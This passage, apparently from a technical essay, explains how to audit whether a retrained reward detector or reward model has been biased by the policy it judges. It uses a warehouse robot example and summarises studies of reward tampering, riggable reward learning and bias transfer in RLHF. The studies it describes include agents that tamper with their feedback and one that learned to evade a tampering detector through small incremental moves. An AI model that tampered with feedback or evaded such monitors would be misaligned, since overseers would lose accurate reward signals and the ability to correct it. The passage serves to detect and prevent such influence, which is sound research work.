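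Genuine fixes also cluster in the situations the policy encounters most. The new images came from the optimized robot's shifts, so its usual placements have dozens of new labels and other placements have few. Suppose the detector fixes 70% of overbroad flags on well-labelled placements and 20% on the rest. If 50 of the optimized robot's 100 overbroad flags are on well-labelled placements, it gets 35 + 10 = 45 fixes. If 16 of the early robot's 60 overbroad flags are on well-labelled placements, it gets about 11 + 9 = 20. These totals match the audit's figures, even though nobody favoured either robot.

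If this explanation is right, more labels on the optimized robot's placements should also have helped the detector recognize real blockages there, so it should have closed a larger share of this robot's exploits than of the early robot's. It closed 11% of the optimized robot's exploits and 38% of the early robot's (z of about 3.9). Extra labels alone can't explain that difference. The engineers may have collected labels mainly for loads that the old detector had flagged, because people complained about those. That would be selective correction, even if it was an honest mistake.

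### Splitting the excess favour

The covariance formula for T makes it possible to do this comparison for all kinds of load at once. In that formula, T = Cov(w, d), where d is the change in a load's reward and w is how many times more often the optimized policy produces it. Let Z be a description that sorts loads into groups, such as the old verdict together with the audit label. The law of total covariance then gives

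T = E[Cov(w, d | Z)] + Cov(E[w | Z], E[d | Z]).

The within-group part, E[Cov(w, d | Z)], is positive if, among loads with the same description, the detector's verdicts became more favourable on those the optimized policy produces more often. The remaining term, the between-group part, is what T would be if the detector had treated loads with the same description alike, whichever policy produced them.

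Both can be worked out from the audit table. For the between-group part, take how much each group's share grows from the early robot to the optimized one, and multiply it by the early robot's average d in that group:

0.04 × 0.333 − 0.11 × 0.375 − 0.05 × 0.025 + 0.10 × 0.007 = −0.028.

For the within-group part, take the optimized robot's share of each group and multiply it by the difference between the two robots' average d:

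0.10 × 0.117 + 0.15 × 0.262 + 0.15 × 0.075 + 0.60 × 0.002 = 0.063.

The sum is 0.035, as before. The optimized robot has nearly four times as many exploits as the early one, so equal treatment should have reduced its lead by 0.028. Unequal treatment added 0.063 to its lead, nearly twice the excess favour that the engineers first measured. About 0.039 of this comes from exploits left open, 0.012 from additional overbreadth fixes and 0.011 from wrong clearances.

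The result depends on what goes into Z. If the engineers add whether a load is borderline, nearly all of the 0.011 from wrong clearances moves from the within-group part to the between-group part. Adding the number of nearby labels would do the same to the 0.012 from overbreadth fixes. Adding too much detail makes the test useless, because if Z describes each image completely, w and d no longer vary within a group, and the within-group part is zero however biased the retraining was towards the policy.

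Z should therefore contain only features on which an unbiased retraining may reasonably depend. A load's distance from the old boundary seems to qualify, but the angle at which the robot sets it down doesn't. It is harder to decide whether to include the number of nearby labels, because somebody chose which images to label. If that choice favoured the robot, adjusting for the number of labels would hide the selective correction the engineers are looking for, so they should report the split both with and without that adjustment.

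### Holding a correction to its stated reason

The engineers can usually justify a genuine fix without mentioning the robot, for example by citing the new guideline's minimum of 1.5 metres of free walkway. Written as a rule, that minimum also counts against the robot in some cases. A load that stays behind the line but leaves only 1.3 metres, such as one next to a pillar, is now a blockage.

The engineers can test the rule by comparing loads over the line that leave a little more than 1.5 metres with loads behind it that leave a little less, matched for lighting and size. Suppose the new detector clears 90% of the loads over the line, as the rule requires, but flags only 20% of those behind it. Then the detector follows the rule mainly where the rule helps the robot. The engineers can check the training labels in the same way. If the labellers flagged nearly all the loads by the pillar, the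 problem lies in the training, perhaps because it included too few such images. If they didn't, the labellers applied the rule only in the robot's favour.

A good repair can also lower a model's score in physics. One CritPt problem required an energy but did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting answers differed by a factor of four. The experts in the audit by Ansari and colleagues added the missing convention. An answer in the other convention, which a lenient grader might have accepted before, is now wrong.

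Zhang used written rules to guard against the auditor's own bias. Each rule described a way the new tests could fail a program unfairly, so adding a rule could only lower the share of rewarded programs that counted as truly wrong. That share, which was the evidence for the claim that bad code had earned reward, fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as the rules improved. A figure that could only be adjusted downward is more convincing than one that could have been adjusted in either direction. The fall also shows how much an audit's result can depend on how carefully its rules are written.

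Another check is to test the new detector on cases the policy never produces. The engineers could park staff trolleys over the line with 1.6 metres left clear, or set loads down on the side of the aisle that the robot doesn't use. If remaining width is the reason for the fix, the new detector should clear these as well. If it clears 90% of the robot's placements but only 40% of equally roomy staged ones, the fix depends on something specific to the robot's placements rather than on remaining width alone. Some drop is normal, because detectors do worse on unfamiliar images. The engineers can estimate how much to expect by measuring the drop for the fix for loads in marked bays, which nobody disputes.

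### Relabelling blind

An auditor who knows that a load is the robot's, or that the new detector cleared it, may judge it differently. Clinical trials provide the best evidence on how much this matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, pooled objective and subjective outcomes and found that blinding outcome assessors made almost no difference. But for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, with odds ratios 0.64 times those in blinded trials (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, also found signs of exaggeration. The evidence was of low certainty for comparisons between trials, but of moderate certainty for three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials.

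Blinding therefore matters most for loads that auditors must judge by eye, and less where they can measure the remaining width. The engineers should mix both robots' loads, remove time stamps and detector verdicts, and afterwards ask the auditors to guess which robot left each load. If they guess much better than chance, they could identify the robot from the load itself. Reviewers can use other people's analysis and stay independent if they see it after making their own judgments. In OpenAI's second benchmark audit, five engineers judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated findings.

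Blind checks can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. Zhang had to void an initial blind audit of 24 programs because eight verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. In a replacement check, evidence overturned the verdicts on 6 of 20 programs that had been counted as wrong. Zhang then stopped sampling, audited everything, and adopted a rule that any future check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels are sound.

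Even blind auditors make mistakes, and if the error rates are known the engineers can correct for them. Dobi and colleagues use a formula from medical screening,

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f),

where r is the fraction of real violations that the labeller recognizes and f is the fraction of innocent cases that the labeller calls violations. Suppose the auditors recognize 95% of blockages but also call 10% of harmless loads blockages. The optimized robot's 15 wrong clearances then shrink to about 11 and the early robot's 5 to about 3. After correcting the number of correct flags in the same way, the rates are about 7% and 1.4%, so the gap remains.

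This assumes that the auditors are equally accurate for both robots. Dobi and colleagues warn that a labeller's error rates may vary with how risky or how widely seen the content is, and they estimate those rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample. If the engineers can't do that, they can calculate how much error would change the conclusion, as Fogliato and colleagues did with arrest records. If six of the 15 loads were really harmless, z would fall from 3 to 1.7. Six wrong labels among the optimized robot's 1,000 loads would therefore be enough to change the conclusion, if all six were on loads counted as wrongly cleared. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that the effect of missing offences on a comparison between groups depended both on how many were missing and on whether the tool had rated those offenders as high or low risk.

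### Concepts without an agreed definition

One objection is that all this assumes each case has a true label. We may be able to settle whether a load blocks a walkway by measuring, but reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Saying that the new detector "wrongly cleared" such a reply would then only mean that the auditors disagree with the detector.

The objection is right that an audit can't settle what the concept ought to mean, but an audit can test whether the detector applies one meaning evenly. If the engineers fix a definition before retraining, they can check whether the detector's departures from it favour the optimized policy, and whether they favour it more than the reference policy. Someone who would have chosen a different definition can still accept the result. Dobi and colleagues take this approach to measuring harmful content. Their labeller's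 false alarms are typically borderline items that may well annoy users, but the team counts them as errors because they don't break the written policy. When such items keep turning up, experts decide whether the written policy is ambiguous and needs clarifying.

The calculation can also include disagreement among auditors. If three of five auditors call a cleared load a blockage, it counts as 0.6 of a wrong clearance and 0.4 of an overbreadth fix. This changes how F divides between correct flips and errors, but not F itself. The engineers could also repeat the audit under two or three rival definitions. If the detector treats the two policies unevenly under all of them, the choice of definition can't explain the difference.

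However, the definition itself can favour the policy. If most of the robot's loads leave 1.55 metres clear and the managers settle on 1.5, a detector could apply the rule with perfect consistency and still give the robot a large gain. Fixing the number before anyone sees where the robot leaves its loads helps prevent this. When the definition changes during retraining, as it did when the 1.5-metre rule replaced a ban on crossing the line, the engineers should classify every flip under both versions. Flips that are correct only under the new version measure how much the policy gained from the change of definition. The audit can't justify that gain, but a practical reason for the 1.5-metre rule, such as the width of a pallet truck, might.

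## Testing whether the policy influenced the correction

A new detector can favour the robot even if the robot had no effect on the detector. If the managers chose the 1.5-metre rule because pallet trucks need that much room, the robot benefits from the rule but didn't cause it. Excess favour can't distinguish this from a change that the robot caused, because it only measures how much the optimized policy gained compared with another one. To tell the two apart, the engineers need to know what the new detector would have been like if a different policy had been running while they collected their data.

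### Which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues make this precise with the example of a child who asks either the mother or the father which career to pursue. The child hears "banker" or "doctor" and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The kind of learning this is depends on what each parent would say.

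| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | What choosing a parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since both answers reveal the same fact |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Change the result, but not its average |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", for certain | Riggable | Decide the result |

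In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function is a fact about the world, and the agent's actions only affect what it learns about that fact. Unriggability is a weaker requirement. It only requires that the agent's actions don't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. With independent parents, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer, so there was no fact for it to discover.

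Let e(h) be the average reward function the agent expects to end up with after a history h of actions and observations. In an unriggable process, every possible action a satisfies

e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) · e(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe next. This is the martingale property that calibrated probabilities have, with the added condition that it holds whatever the agent does.

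Retraining a faulty detector usually breaks the martingale property for a reason other than rigging. If the old detector was overbroad or exploited, the new one should differ from it on average, so a nonzero F is weak evidence of rigging. The engineers should instead test the added condition by checking whether the average result of retraining depends on which policy was in the loop.

An agent that can rig its reward may give up some reward to do so. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1. With either reward function held fixed, asking the father would have scored higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of loss.

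The agent may also avoid learning. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but the agent's reward stayed an even mixture of the doctor and banker rewards until it asked. It learned to avoid both parents and go straight to the banker's money, which scored 4.9 points under the mixed reward and −0.1 under the doctor reward function. A robot could do something similar by leaving its awkward loads where staff rarely walk, so that nobody complains about them or labels them.

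Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Retraining a detector on images from the robot's own shifts fits that description, so the engineers should expect some influence and try to measure its size and direction.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a process that an agent cannot bias on average but can completely reverse. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and plays to lose.

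Suppose a coin toss decides each week which of two aisles a robot works in, and engineers use its work log to install a stricter detector in that aisle. If the robot can corrupt the log so that the strict detector goes to the other aisle, each aisle still gets it in about half the weeks, but the robot never works under it. Averaging each aisle's detector over a year would show nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the engineers would have to match each week's detector to that week's work before averaging.

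Watching how the agent behaves isn't enough to tell whether it can influence what it learns, either. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of worlds, with the same expected rewards and therefore the same best behaviour. In the example with independent parents, let B and D be the banker and doctor reward functions. Suppose the true reward is 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother then averages the first and last rewards, which gives B. It therefore acts as it did before, although it is now learning about a fixed fact.

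### How a policy can affect its detector

The robot's behaviour determines which cases the engineers see and label, so the new detector can be more accurate on the robot's usual placements than on others, even if every label is correct.

A policy can also change the labels themselves. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which may learn to make the user easier to please. The robot influences its labellers less directly, through placements that look harmless on camera. These can mislead people as well as the detector and cause differential misclassification.

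People may not label the new data at all. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* pairs an answer from the new policy with one from its predecessor, and labels the newer answer as better because the policy has just been optimized. The old reward model then discards a pair only if it scores the older answer higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the previous policy's answers. Retraining on the remaining pairs pushes up the new policy's scores relative to the old one's, so T should be positive by design. Yet the retrained reward model became more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where it matched GPT-4o. The newer answers were presumably better on the whole, so the policy's influence on the reward model seems to have been mostly beneficial here.

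### Classifiers that label their own training data

The same arrangement can go wrong gradually, even if nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, model a classifier that decides whom to accept, for example to a university. Applicants know the previous year's classifier and change their features to pass it if the benefit outweighs the effort. These changes are real improvements, such as better preparation, so they also make applicants more likely to be qualified.

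Each year the classifier learns from all the earlier data, plus N recent applicants labelled by its own last version and K people labelled by humans. Those K people are a sample of the general population, not of the applicants who adapted. The theory assumes that the classifier can fit its training data perfectly, and that a higher value of any feature makes a person more likely to be qualified.

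Under these assumptions, Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every round. One of their illustrations has a training set of four people, two of them labelled qualified. Four new applicants then adapt, and three of them really are qualified, but the classifier accepts all four and labels them accordingly. With two more people labelled by humans, one of them qualified, seven of the ten labels are now positive. The next classifier learns from these labels and becomes more lenient. In general, if s_t is the share of positive labels in round t and a_t is the acceptance rate,

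s_t = [(tN + (t − 1)K)·s_{t−1} + N·a_{t−1} + K·s_0] / [(t + 1)N + tK].

The classifier's own labels pull the share up towards the acceptance rate, and the human labels pull it back towards where it started. If K/N is below some threshold, there are too few human labels to stop the drift, and the classifier eventually accepts everyone. The threshold depends on the population, the human labels and how hard it is for people to change, and Xie and Zhang have no formula for it.

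Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified may fall. Once the classifier is more lenient, fewer people need to improve, and those who do can improve less. Xie and Zhang prove that the share falls or stays level after the first round of adaptation if certain curves describing the population are convex. The share never drops below where it was before anyone adapted, because adapting never makes anyone less qualified in this model.

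They tested the theory by retraining logistic regression models for 15 rounds, usually with 20 people labelled by the model for every one labelled by a human. They used four populations: two invented, one generated from German credit records, and one fitted to real credit card applications. In all four, the acceptance rate trended upwards and the share of people who were truly qualified fell after the first round. The credit card data violated every assumption of the theory, and its trends matched the predictions only roughly. When humans supplied all the labels, the gap between the two rates stayed about constant, which supports the explanation that training on the model's own labels causes the drift. The changes were also much milder when people didn't adapt.

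Their proof also shows that, on average, each new classifier accepts everyone the old one would have accepted, plus some others. Favour is therefore never negative for any fixed group of people, but excess favour can be. Applicants who adapted to the old classifier already pass it and gain nothing when it loosens, while people just below the old boundary do gain. If the engineers treated the adapted applicants as the optimized policy, T could be zero or negative even though their adaptation caused the change. A policy can therefore influence a detector without gaining immediately, then benefit later by moving into the region the detector newly accepts.

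Xie and Zhang address this by keeping the classifier's uncertainty in the labels. If the classifier gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, it labels them qualified with probability 0.6 instead of always. They prove that this preserves, in expectation, the relationship between features and labels that the human labellers first set, so any bias in the human labels also remains.

### A bias that comes with better answers

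The strongest demonstration of a policy influencing its own reward model comes from an experiment designed to produce that effect. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A choice records which answer is better but not why, so if a model's better answers share an irrelevant habit, the reward model may learn to reward that habit.

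Hahm and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to link answer quality with a bias. When a request contained the phrase "can you", the model was meant to write, with equal probability, either an accurate and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful or harmful answer that didn't mention it. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 requests, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best answer to each request with the worst.

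In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When twenty people judged answers to about 1,000 of the requests, the figures were similar (36.05% and 1.31%). Between two answers that were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, the share of the policy's answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00.

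That rise could have happened even if the policy had not influenced the reward model. Hahm and colleagues also tested four reward models made by other people, which chose the "AI" version of matched answers only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time. When these models picked the best of several answers from the biased policy, mentions of "AI" still increased, because that policy's good answers contained the word. For a better test, they used the reward model trained on the biased policy's data to train two other language models that had no such link between quality and the keyword. Mentions rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Some of the bias had therefore passed into the reward model and could affect unrelated policies.

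The link can be weak. Picking the best of 16 answers raised mentions of "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% when the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise them when the two kinds were about equally good. In another test, ordinary preference data produced the effect when just 5% of the pairs favoured the keyword. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether ordinary training creates such links by itself.

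They then tried to remedy the bias by retraining repeatedly. Counting the original training as the first round, they ran four more. In each, they took the best policy so far, collected and ranked its answers to 2,560 new requests, added the resulting pairs to the old data and trained a new reward model. They then restarted the policy from its original version. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth, but answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

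The remedy worked by diluting the biased pairs with uninformative ones. The best policies mentioned "AI" in nearly every answer, so in most of the new pairs both answers did, and the choice between them gave no information about the keyword. The share of such pairs rose from 3.12% to 64.52%, while the share in which only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. Pairs in which only the rejected answer mentioned it, which would have trained the reward model to penalize the keyword, never exceeded 0.12% of the data. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, which had no planted link between quality and a bias, restarting the policy and keeping all the data narrowed the gap between the reward model and its judge. An unbiased judge and a good retraining schedule may therefore not be enough if the policy determines which answers the judge compares.

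### The policy-swap test

The most direct test for influence is to change the policy and see whether the new detector changes with it. The engineers could train two robots from the same starting point against the same old detector, but steer them towards different exploits. Robot A leaves loads at the edge of the walkway, and robot B leaves them behind pillars, where they are partly hidden from the camera. The engineers then retrain the old detector twice, once with new images from A's shifts and once with new images from B's, keeping the guideline, labelling team, number of images and training procedure the same.

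They then score stored loads from both robots with both new detectors. Suppose the average rewards per load are as follows.

| | Detector retrained with A | Detector retrained with B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A's loads | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Robot B's loads | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Each robot scores higher under the detector that it helped to produce. The average advantage is

S = [(0.90 − 0.78) + (0.80 − 0.74)] / 2 = 0.09.

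*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar cross-comparison in its theory of predictions that change what they predict. Its "decoupled performative risk" is the error one model makes on data that arise when a different model is in use. The paper uses this risk to define performative stability, the state that Wolf and colleagues discuss for repeated retraining. The swap test instead checks whether a detector gives unusually favourable scores to the policy that supplied its data.

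S also equals half the change in A's lead over B when one detector replaces the other. The lead is 0.16 under the first detector and −0.02 under the second, so S is 0.09. If one detector is equally more lenient with both robots, A's lead doesn't change. If A is simply the better robot, its lead is larger by the same amount under both detectors, so the difference between the two leads doesn't change. The calculation doesn't use the old detector's scores, so the general fall in scores that the optimizer's curse predicts when an exploited detector is replaced doesn't distort S.

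One detector of each kind isn't enough, because two retrainings differ by chance. With four of each, the engineers have eight values of A's lead over B. If the four detectors retrained with A give the four largest leads, the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, as in Fisher's tea experiment. With three of each, it can't be lower than 1/20. Each retraining should have its own images and labelling session.

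The test is expensive because it requires two full training runs, eight rounds of collecting and labelling images, and usually a simulator or a spare part of the warehouse. The robots must also have different exploits. If both learn to leave loads at the edge, S will be near zero even if the robots completely determine the outcome of retraining. The engineers can block a different exploit during each robot's training, but the robots may then differ from the one in use.

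S also doesn't measure favour that any robot would receive. If managers want better delivery figures, labellers may be lenient with whatever robot is working, and both new detectors will favour both robots. To detect this, the engineers can add a third set of retrainings with images from the human staff's deliveries. If the detectors retrained on robot data favour both robots more than those retrained on staff data do, the presence of a robot made a difference, even if it didn't matter which one.

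*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses the same kind of matched comparison to decide whether a reinforcement learning agent should learn from a new experience. The method trains one copy of the agent with the experience and another without it for the same number of steps, then scores both with the same frozen estimate of future reward. The agent keeps the experience only if it doesn't lower the score. Across four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited faults in the reward.

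The estimate is frozen so that the experience under test cannot change the standard used to judge it. It must also be accurate from the start, so Opryshko and colleagues need starting data that contain no exploits. They prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. To limit computation, they run the comparison only when the observed reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted. The warehouse engineers could similarly run the swap test only after a retraining with a large unexplained T.

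### When an honest correction follows the policy

A positive S shows that the policy influenced the new detector, but the influence may be legitimate. Suppose the old detector wrongly flagged many harmless loads at the edge, and only robot A's shifts, not robot B's, supply the images needed to fix this. The detector retrained with A will then flag A less often because it makes fewer of these errors.

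Audit labels can separate the two cases. Suppose the engineers audit 1,000 loads from each robot. On A's loads, the detector retrained with A clears 90 more harmless loads and 30 more blockages than the detector retrained with B, a difference of 120. On B's loads, the detector retrained with B clears 70 more harmless loads and 10 fewer blockages than the detector retrained with A, a net difference of 60. Harmless loads then contribute (0.09 + 0.07)/2 = 0.08 to S, and blockages contribute (0.03 − 0.01)/2 = 0.01.

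Most of the influence in this example is therefore a repair that each robot's data made possible. The remaining 0.01 is small, but it should have been negative in an unbiased retraining, because images from a robot's shifts should also help the detector catch that robot's blockages. Robot B's results fit this expectation but robot A's don't, so the engineers should check how people labelled the edge placements.

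They can check by having auditors label a few hundred images of A's placements blind, then adding those images to the data used to retrain the detector with B. If the two detectors then agree about A's loads, A affected the correction only by providing evidence about edge placements. If the detector retrained with A still rates A's loads more favourably, its labels or training differed in some way that this evidence doesn't explain.

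The same approach can identify how the influence worked. The engineers can repeat A's retraining with a random sample of its loads instead of those that drew complaints. If S falls, the choice of cases was responsible. They can also have new people relabel the original images blind, then retrain on the new labels. If that lowers S, the first labellers were responsible. If the old detector supplied some of the labels, the engineers can replace those with human ones to test whether self-labelling was the cause.

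Retraining on correct labels may still not produce a good detector. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study simple prediction problems in which the data change in response to the model. Repeated retraining can reach the best possible model if the model affects only the average of the data, but it can settle on a worse one if the model also affects their spread, even when every label is correct. The policy may therefore have caused a poor result even if the engineers find no wrong labels.

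### Separating the action from the feedback

Engineers can also try to prevent the influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest learning from what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize whatever reward people write down an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is told instead to maximize the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, a forged note gives it no information about that reward. For the warehouse, this would mean retraining the detector on loads left by the human staff. The robot couldn't influence this data, but it might not include the placements that made retraining necessary.

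Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, which lets the agent's own policy choose the cases but separates the action the agent takes from the one people judge. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the tampering distorts the other action's score. Because the two actions were drawn independently, training doesn't reinforce the tampering.

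The proof requires the tampering to add the same amount c to the score of any action the agent might ask about. Let k be that action and g(k) the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is then

E[(approval(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[approval(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent drew the two actions independently. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once. Tampering therefore drops out of the average update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent carries out the same action it gets feedback on, so c depends on k and doesn't drop out.

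Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. Two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes, with returns of 13.7 and 11.9. An agent with secure feedback, and so no reason to tamper, disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8.

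They also used a learned tampering detector to penalize the standard agent. The detector had caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without triggering the detector.

The design makes two important assumptions. One is that the supervisor's approval is accurate and accounts for long-term consequences, which matters because the agent looks no further ahead than the next answer. In the experiments, a network trained on the true reward acted as the supervisor. People may find the task harder, especially because they must judge actions whose results they never see.

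The other assumption, that tampering raises all scores equally, is less plausible for detectors. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score specifically for queries about that same action, and acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such actions. A robot that makes edge placements look harmless on camera does something very similar. After retraining, the detector will be more lenient with edge placements than with anything else, so the robot would still benefit when it later queried the detector about one.

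The warehouse engineers could still borrow the basic idea by drawing placements at random from the robot's policy and having staff set down similar loads in those positions, without copying the robot's exact learned angles. Auditors would then measure the remaining width on site instead of judging it from the camera image. The robot would still influence which positions people examine, but not how the loads there look. This costs much more than labelling stored images, and it works only if the staged loads are similar enough to the robot's for the detector to apply what it learns from them.

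## Judging consistency across many versions

The warehouse engineers will retrain the detector many times, and a bias towards the robot that is too small to worry about in one version may matter a great deal after twenty. "Consistently" could mean that the changes favour the robot in most versions, on average, or by a total that keeps growing.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose audits measure how much each version changes the share of the robot's loads that the detector wrongly accepts. If 15 of 20 versions raise the share by 0.2 percentage points and the other five lower it by 1 point, most versions favour the robot, but the share falls by 2 points overall. If 19 versions lower it by 0.1 points and one raises it by 4, the average change is positive only because of that one version, which the engineers should investigate separately. If all 20 versions raise it by 0.5 points, the definitions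 agree, and the share rises by 10 points overall.

### Small steps that add up

A change of half a percentage point between versions is easy to miss. On 1,000 audited loads, the new version might miss ten blockages that its predecessor reported and report five that its predecessor missed. McNemar's test then gives a z of 5/√15, or 1.3, which is not statistically significant. After twenty such steps, the latest version might miss 150 blockages that the first one reported and report 50 that the first one missed. Comparing those two versions directly gives a z of 100/√200, or 7.1.

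Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug regulators call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing diagnostic models that were 2.5 percentage points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. The approval rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved model and allowed a loss of up to 5 points. It approved about nine updates, and both sensitivity and specificity fell from about 0.79 to 0.72.

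Comparing only with the first version can fail too. In a second simulation, the first model was poor, with both measures near 0.70, and later proposals alternately improved and worsened. Almost every proposal beat the first model, so the rule approved about 42 updates and ended at 0.75, while stricter rules reached 0.80. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each proposal against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full error rate without a correction for the number of tests.

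For the warehouse, the comparison needs a fixed set of audited loads that the engineers never use for training. If every version is scored on the same loads, the changes between successive versions add up exactly to the total change from the first version to the last. This doesn't hold when each change is measured on that month's new loads, because the way the robot places loads changes over time. But a fixed set can't include placements that the robot adopts later, so the engineers should add an audited sample at every retraining and score it with the first version as well.

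The robot's changing habits also weaken any guarantee about approvals. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), which is about medical software, explains that the usual methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better model kept changing, one of their strict rules did slightly worse on average than never updating.

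### Why a sign test over versions misleads

If each version of the detector had an even chance of favouring the robot, independently of the others, 15 or more out of 20 would favour it about 2% of the time. Successive versions are rarely independent, though. Wolf and colleagues trained every round's reward model from the same starting weights, and in their best configuration, three-quarters of the fourth reward model's training data had also been used to train the third. If one lenient labeller's work gradually makes up more of the training data, that alone can produce a long run of versions that favour the robot.

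Dependence between successive changes can also hide a consistent tendency to favour the robot. If version 3 is unusually harsh by chance, the change from version 2 to version 3 goes against the robot, and the change from version 3 to version 4 will probably favour it. These reversals make the signs alternate more often than coin tosses would. The robot also keeps adapting, so each version is applied to a different policy.

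A 50:50 split may also be the wrong expectation, because honest retraining often lowers an optimized policy's reward. If each honestly retrained version had only a 30% chance of favouring the policy, 20 independent versions would include ten or more favourable ones only about 5% of the time, even though ten out of 20 looks balanced.

Finally, the engineers will want to look at the results after every version. If they apply a one-sided 5% sign test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 versions is about 10%, even if each change is equally likely to favour or disfavour the policy, and it keeps rising with more versions. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

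### A test for use after every version

Let s be +1 if a version leans towards the robot and −1 if it leans against it. The null hypothesis is that, given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of the next s is at most zero. Start with 1, and after each version multiply by

1 + k·s,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose before they see the result. The product is the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction k of it, at even odds, that the next version will favour the robot.

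If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's money can't grow on average, because

E[new product | past] = old product × (1 + k·E[s | past]) ≤ old product.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected amount of money is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability P, the expected amount is also at least 20·P, so P can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it in gambling terms, as a limit of one half on the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets.

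The engineers can check after every version and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 20. With k = 0.5, this takes eight favourable versions in a row, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With k close to 1, it takes five, since 2⁵ is 32.

The versions don't have to be independent, because the null hypothesis takes the past into account. But a rebound after an unusually harsh version would violate the null hypothesis, even if the retraining were honest. To avoid this, the engineers can retrain a control detector on the previous version's data with a new random seed. They set s to +1 if the new version's error asymmetry on the robot's loads is more favourable than the control's, to −1 if it is less favourable, and to 0 if they are equal. If the new labels don't favour the robot, s should be +1 no more than about half the time. Using error asymmetry also keeps correct overbreadth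 fixes from counting as evidence against the engineers.

### Choosing k

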